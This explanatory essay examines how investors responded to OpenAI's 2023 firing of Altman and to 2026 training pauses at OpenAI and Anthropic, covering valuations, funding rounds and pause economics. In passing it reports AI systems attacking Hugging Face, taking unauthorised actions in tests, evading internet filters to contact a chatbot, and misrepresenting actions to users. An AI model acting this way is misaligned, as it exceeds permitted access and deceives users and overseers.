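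## What investors did when boards acted in 2023 and 2026

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, against the wishes of the company's investors, and five days later agreed to take him back. The investors had no vote. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work for safety reasons, and no investor is known to have withheld money in response.

### Altman's dismissal and return

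On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman. The board's statement said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples and announced no slowdown in training or releases.

Emmett Shear, who briefly served as OpenAI's interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, although many people assumed at the time that it had. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI's next board and concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was part of the reason for the distrust. The episode is therefore evidence on whether investors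 without votes can reverse a board's decision, but the dispute was not over a pause.

Investors held capped profit rights in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. Its operating agreement advised them to view their investment as something like a donation. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of Sam Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. Forbes reported the next day that investors hoped a staff revolt, the threat of a lawsuit and Microsoft withholding computing credits would force the board to back down.

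The investors' most immediate financial threat was to the employees' money. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times that of a similar sale earlier that year. The sale had not closed, so the buyers could probably still withdraw. OpenAI would have lost no money, because the proceeds were going to the employees who sold. But staff who expected large payouts that winter had a strong reason to want Altman back, and the sale went ahead at the same valuation after he returned.

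Microsoft's ability to withhold computing credits was a bigger threat to OpenAI. Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft promised in January 2023, and that much of the promised sum was cloud computing. Without that computing, OpenAI could not have kept ChatGPT running for long. But Microsoft's own products depended on OpenAI's models, and refusing to deliver might have breached its contract. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that the company remained committed to the partnership, and there is no public evidence that it held anything back.

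A lawsuit was the weakest of these options because the directors owed their duties to a charity's mission, the investors had accepted terms that said so, and a court case would have taken months. Reuters reported on 20 November that some investors were taking legal advice, but none is known to have sued over the dismissal.

Microsoft's job offers mattered much more. On 20 November Nadella announced that Altman would lead a new research group at Microsoft with Greg Brockman, who had resigned as OpenAI's president in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote in the letter that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to dismiss Altman.

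The staff's threat was probably decisive. Without its researchers, OpenAI would have been worth little to anyone, and the employees could have left within days. Microsoft made the threat more credible because it could pay the staff, supply computing power and use its licence to OpenAI's existing technology. If Microsoft had offered nothing, many employees would have had to weigh their loyalty to Altman against their shares, salaries and, in some cases, visas. If the staff had backed the board, the investors' lawsuit would have been doubtful, the share sale would no longer have influenced anyone, and Microsoft could not have withheld computing credits without hurting itself.

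Altman returned under an agreement reached late on 21 November. Toner, Sutskever and another director, Tasha McCauley, left the board, and a new board of three took over. Microsoft then gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

A board that ordered a long pause would face a similar risk if its staff disagreed. But it might be in a better position than the 2023 board, which never gave its employees evidence they could assess. Directors who halted training because of alarming test results could show those results to the researchers, many of whom might already share their concern. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Supporting a halt at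 their own company alone would go much further, and such a halt could reduce the value of their stock.

The 2023 share sale is long over, and OpenAI now buys computing from several suppliers. A well-funded rival could still offer jobs to a paused lab's staff, whether or not it had invested in that lab.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning runs meant to prepare a model for release. In these runs, a model receives rewards for completing tasks well. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). It released its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers less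 than a week later.

Anthropic had found that its models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the next day it had resumed most of the work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Axios added that both labs were slowing some releases and training, but "neither is stopping".

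OpenAI's September pause was broader. After an agent in training got around the filters that restricted its internet access and contacted a public chatbot, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, along with other work in which those models used tools. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company set no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

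On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. The model was more persistent at its tasks than earlier versions, but it more often misrepresented its actions to users and used tools without permission, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further for later releases. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, giving customers an immediate alternative.

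| Action | How long it lasted | Money that followed | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | No SoftBank instalment fell due during it | $852 billion in March |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks; mostly over by 1 September | $26 billion from seven technology companies in November, besides the public offering | $965 billion in May; about $1.5 trillion at listing |
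| OpenAI's September pause | No end date set | SoftBank's $10 billion on 1 October | $1.4 trillion sought on 29 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Release cancelled | About $11 billion by 6 November, $15 billion by a later count | $1.25 trillion |

### What investors paid after the pauses

SoftBank paid OpenAI the last $10 billion of its commitment on 1 October, the date SoftBank Group had set in February and about a week after OpenAI announced the wider pause. Either SoftBank did not think the pause gave it grounds to refuse to close, or it chose not to use them. The payment is weaker evidence of what SoftBank thought of the pause, because the contract already required it to pay.

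SoftBank's financing is somewhat better evidence. In September it sold $11.1 billion of bonds to help fund its OpenAI investment. CNA describes the sale as the largest ever of high-yield corporate bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. The buyers had no contract with OpenAI and could have declined to buy after a summer of security incidents. However, they were lending to SoftBank, which has other assets it could use to repay them.

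SoftBank also planned to join OpenAI's autumn round, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps*. A group from the United Arab Emirates that included the state-backed fund MGX was expected to be the largest participant. These investors offered new money voluntarily after OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and cancelled a release, which is the clearest sign that they could accept a pause of that size.

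Nvidia's record is harder to interpret because its published figures don't show when it paid OpenAI. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, reports that its purchases of other companies' stock were nearly twelve times the amount a year earlier. About $16 billion of those purchases came in the quarter from late July to 25 October, according to UA.News' *Nvidia’s private-company stakes rise to $65.5 billion*. Both of OpenAI's training pauses occurred in that quarter.

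Press reports before the signing might suggest that Nvidia was paying its $30 billion to OpenAI in three equal instalments. If so, the $16 billion it spent on stock that quarter would cover one instalment, but the money could equally have gone to other companies. The $16 billion was down from an average of about $21 billion in the previous two quarters, though the drop could simply reflect when deals closed.

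Nvidia did reduce another kind of support that summer. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, reported on 15 August that Nvidia's backstop, a promise to cover OpenAI's obligations if OpenAI can't pay, had fallen from $250 billion to under $120 billion. The cut came after the Hugging Face attack became public and three days before OpenAI announced its training pause. The reason for it is unclear. The rest of the backstop stayed in place through both pauses, and in November Nvidia still reported $105 billion of guarantees for a data centre project in Ohio that will serve OpenAI.

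Anthropic received no date-based instalments during its pause, so investors had no scheduled payment to make or withhold. However, several of the companies that bought its stock privately in November, including Google, AMD and Broadcom, already had financing or supply agreements with it. They invested a further $26 billion less than three months after Anthropic disclosed that it had halted some training. When it listed, Anthropic priced its shares above the initial range of $70 to $78, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

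Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was among the technology leaders who did not accept Sam Altman's and Dario Amodei's calls for AI companies to slow down. Nvidia owns stock in both OpenAI and Anthropic and sells chips to the whole industry. James Kisner, an equity analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, called Nvidia "double exposed" because weaker AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments.

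A chip supplier that has invested in AI labs sees a pause differently from an ordinary investor. If one lab pauses, its rivals may buy more chips to serve the customers it loses, but if all the labs stop scaling together, chip demand falls everywhere. A joint pause would protect each lab from its competitors while doing the most damage to the suppliers that have invested in them.

### Why OpenAI's price fell

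On 29 September, the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that the company was targeting a valuation of $1.4 trillion, well above its $852 billion valuation in March. OpenAI evidently did not expect its August pause to deter investors.

By late October OpenAI had lowered the round's valuation to $1.25 trillion, and it then reduced the size of the round. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some large investors had shown limited enthusiasm. CNBC later reported that OpenAI had raised $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. After Anthropic's listing, OpenAI was still trying to complete the round and had given investors more time, according to *OpenAI Valuation Pressure Grows as Its Mega Round Stalls* (2026), in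 which the business website Under30CEO relays Financial Times reporting.

The reports attribute the reduced commitments to a fall in AI stocks, unease about the cost of data centres and competition from Anthropic's listing. None of them mentions the pauses. The investors who reduced their commitments did not publicly explain why, so a concern about the pauses could have gone unreported.

A comparison with Anthropic suggests that the market alone could account for the fall of about 11% in the valuation OpenAI asked for. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology stocks dropped sharply on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That is a fall of at least 35%, even though Anthropic had resumed most of its paused work by September. The comparison is rough because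 buyers' estimates differ from a seller's asking price, and part of Anthropic's fall had a separate cause.

In late October, Anthropic briefed prospective investors on its finances, and they lowered their estimate of its value to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, before the worst of the market's fall. Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter, while OpenAI was telling investors that GPT-6 Astra had sped up OpenAI's growth. Investors seem to have cut Anthropic's price by more than a quarter partly because they thought it was falling behind. A lab that fell behind because it had paused could expect a similar cut, without any investor using a contractual right.

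Neither lab had a listed share price during the 2026 pauses, so nobody can measure the market's same-day reaction. Anthropic now has one, and investors would price its next pause within minutes. Index funds will not react, because they buy according to a formula. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that they will buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year.

### A long pause that rivals do not match

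The 2026 pauses were short or partial, and both labs kept selling their best models. OpenAI's revenue rose by about half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, even though the quarter included one training pause and the start of another. Interfax-Ukraine reports that OpenAI had about 100 million paying ChatGPT users. A pause of a few weeks costs a lab little money when it has just released its newest model.

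Anthropic had paused some of its own training that summer, so OpenAI was not strictly alone in pausing. Customers who disliked one lab's caution would have found some at the other.

An example with invented numbers shows why a longer pause could produce a different reaction. Suppose investors think a lab has a 30% chance of leading the market and being worth $3.5 trillion, and would otherwise be worth $300 billion. Its expected value is $1.26 trillion, close to OpenAI's autumn valuation. If a two-week pause reduces its chance of leading by half a percentage point, the lab loses $16 billion in value, or 1.3%. Ordinary movements in technology stock prices would hide a loss of that size.

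If the lab stops scaling for a year while its rivals continue, its chance of leading might fall to 10%. Its value would then be $620 billion, about half of what it was. If its rivals also paused, its chance would stay at 30% and investors would wait longer for their return. Discounted at 10% a year, the lab would be worth about $1.15 trillion. Most of the loss from a long pause therefore comes from rivals continuing to scale.

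A new sale of OpenAI stock at a $620 billion valuation would be a down round for everyone who invested in 2026. OpenAI might need to sell stock soon, because its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter and the $15 billion it raised in the autumn covers only about four months of losses at that rate. A year-long pause would probably overlap with at least one attempt to raise money, a situation the pauses of 2026 barely tested.

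Anthropic has enough cash to last a year without new money, and a lower share price would not force it to sell stock. But its employees' stock would lose value, and they might then leave for a rival, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia would lose less than the example suggests because they have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If one lab paused and its customers moved to the other, these investors would recover part of their loss. They might tolerate a long pause at one lab more easily than SoftBank, whose investment is concentrated in OpenAI, though nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether they would.

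### Why the labs say they will not pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, used to include a pledge to pause if the company could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

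The change removed Anthropic's commitment to pause training, but the board could still choose to do so. In the summer, the company halted some training for weeks without waiting until it was well ahead of OpenAI. The loss of the commitment would matter most in a longer pause, because directors could no longer tell investors that a published rule required it.

Anthropic has since made the same argument about an international pause. According to Fudan University's summary of what appears to be one of its reports, the company claimed that a single lab's pause would achieve much less than a joint one, because the lab would fall behind technically and commercially without making AI development safer overall. The report proposed that well-resourced labs in several countries, including the United States and China, stop under the same conditions and let others verify that they had stopped.

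Anthropic repeated the position to investors in its prospectus. According to thezvi, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whether or not others do, but will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. thezvi adds that the business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The warning may overstate the danger, because companies list every serious risk in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But anyone who bought the stock because of that plan would have reason to see a pause in this research by Anthropic alone as abandoning the plan.

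The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (its rules for dangerous capabilities) similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may not last. Altman also joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) concluded that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does.

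None of these explanations gives investors as the reason. But competition and investor pressure are hard to separate, because investors value a lab largely by its chance of beating its rivals. A lab that says it cannot pause because a competitor would overtake it may also be worried about how its stockholders would respond.

The labs also have a motive to emphasise rivals, since it sounds better than admitting to financial pressure. But people with less to gain from the argument support it too. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for an industry-wide mechanism, and some of them worked at Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies do not depend on outside investors to fund their next model.

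### Did investors accept the pauses or shape them?

The events of 2026 may show that investors will accept a pause when it protects the company. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems and reached government websites. OpenAI faced a Senate hearing, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Releasing a model that misled its users could have cost investors more than delaying it. On this view, SoftBank paid and the autumn investors joined because they wanted the company to fix the problem.

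The timing of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision is good evidence for this reading, because OpenAI cancelled the release just as it was about to ask for $30 billion. If it had feared that investors would punish any sign of caution, it would have had a strong motive to release the model first, or at least to keep quiet about its reasons.

The alternative reading is that investors influence boards before using any of their rights. On this reading, directors know what the next funding round needs, so they propose only pauses that investors will tolerate. In September, Fortune described the two labs as competing to look careful without slowing so much that customers would leave for a more capable rival. OpenAI's August pause ended in time for its flagship launch. Three months before it raised $65 billion and nine months before it listed, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, although this timing alone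 does not show that the fundraising caused the change.

Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI show how investors can change a lab's plans without a contract. In 2025 the companies announced that Nvidia would invest $100 billion in ten instalments as OpenAI deployed new computing capacity, but they never signed a final agreement. Kumar's *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment* says the Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that the deal was on hold because of investors' caution about AI. It says Nvidia then replaced the deal with the $30 billion share purchase. OpenAI lost a planned $70 billion, and no investor had to invoke a veto or a missed milestone. Directors considering a long pause would have to expect that future investors could also cut planned funding.

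Anthropic's investors disagreed about its March 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models, Fortune (2026) reported. Some early backers had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible. Alberto Emprin, who runs the investment firm 3LB Seed Capital, publicly supported Amodei's position. A board might find similar support among investors for a safety pause, but Anthropic has since gone public, and many of its new stockholders did not choose the company for its principles.

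Both readings fit the short pauses, because a board would have chosen a halt of a few weeks whether or not it expected pressure. They would lead to different outcomes if test results called for a year's halt and rivals kept training. On the first reading, a board could explain the danger to its investors and keep most of their support. On the second, it would look for a shorter measure before asking them. The public would probably not hear that the directors had considered a longer pause unless a former director described their meetings or the minutes came out in a lawsuit.
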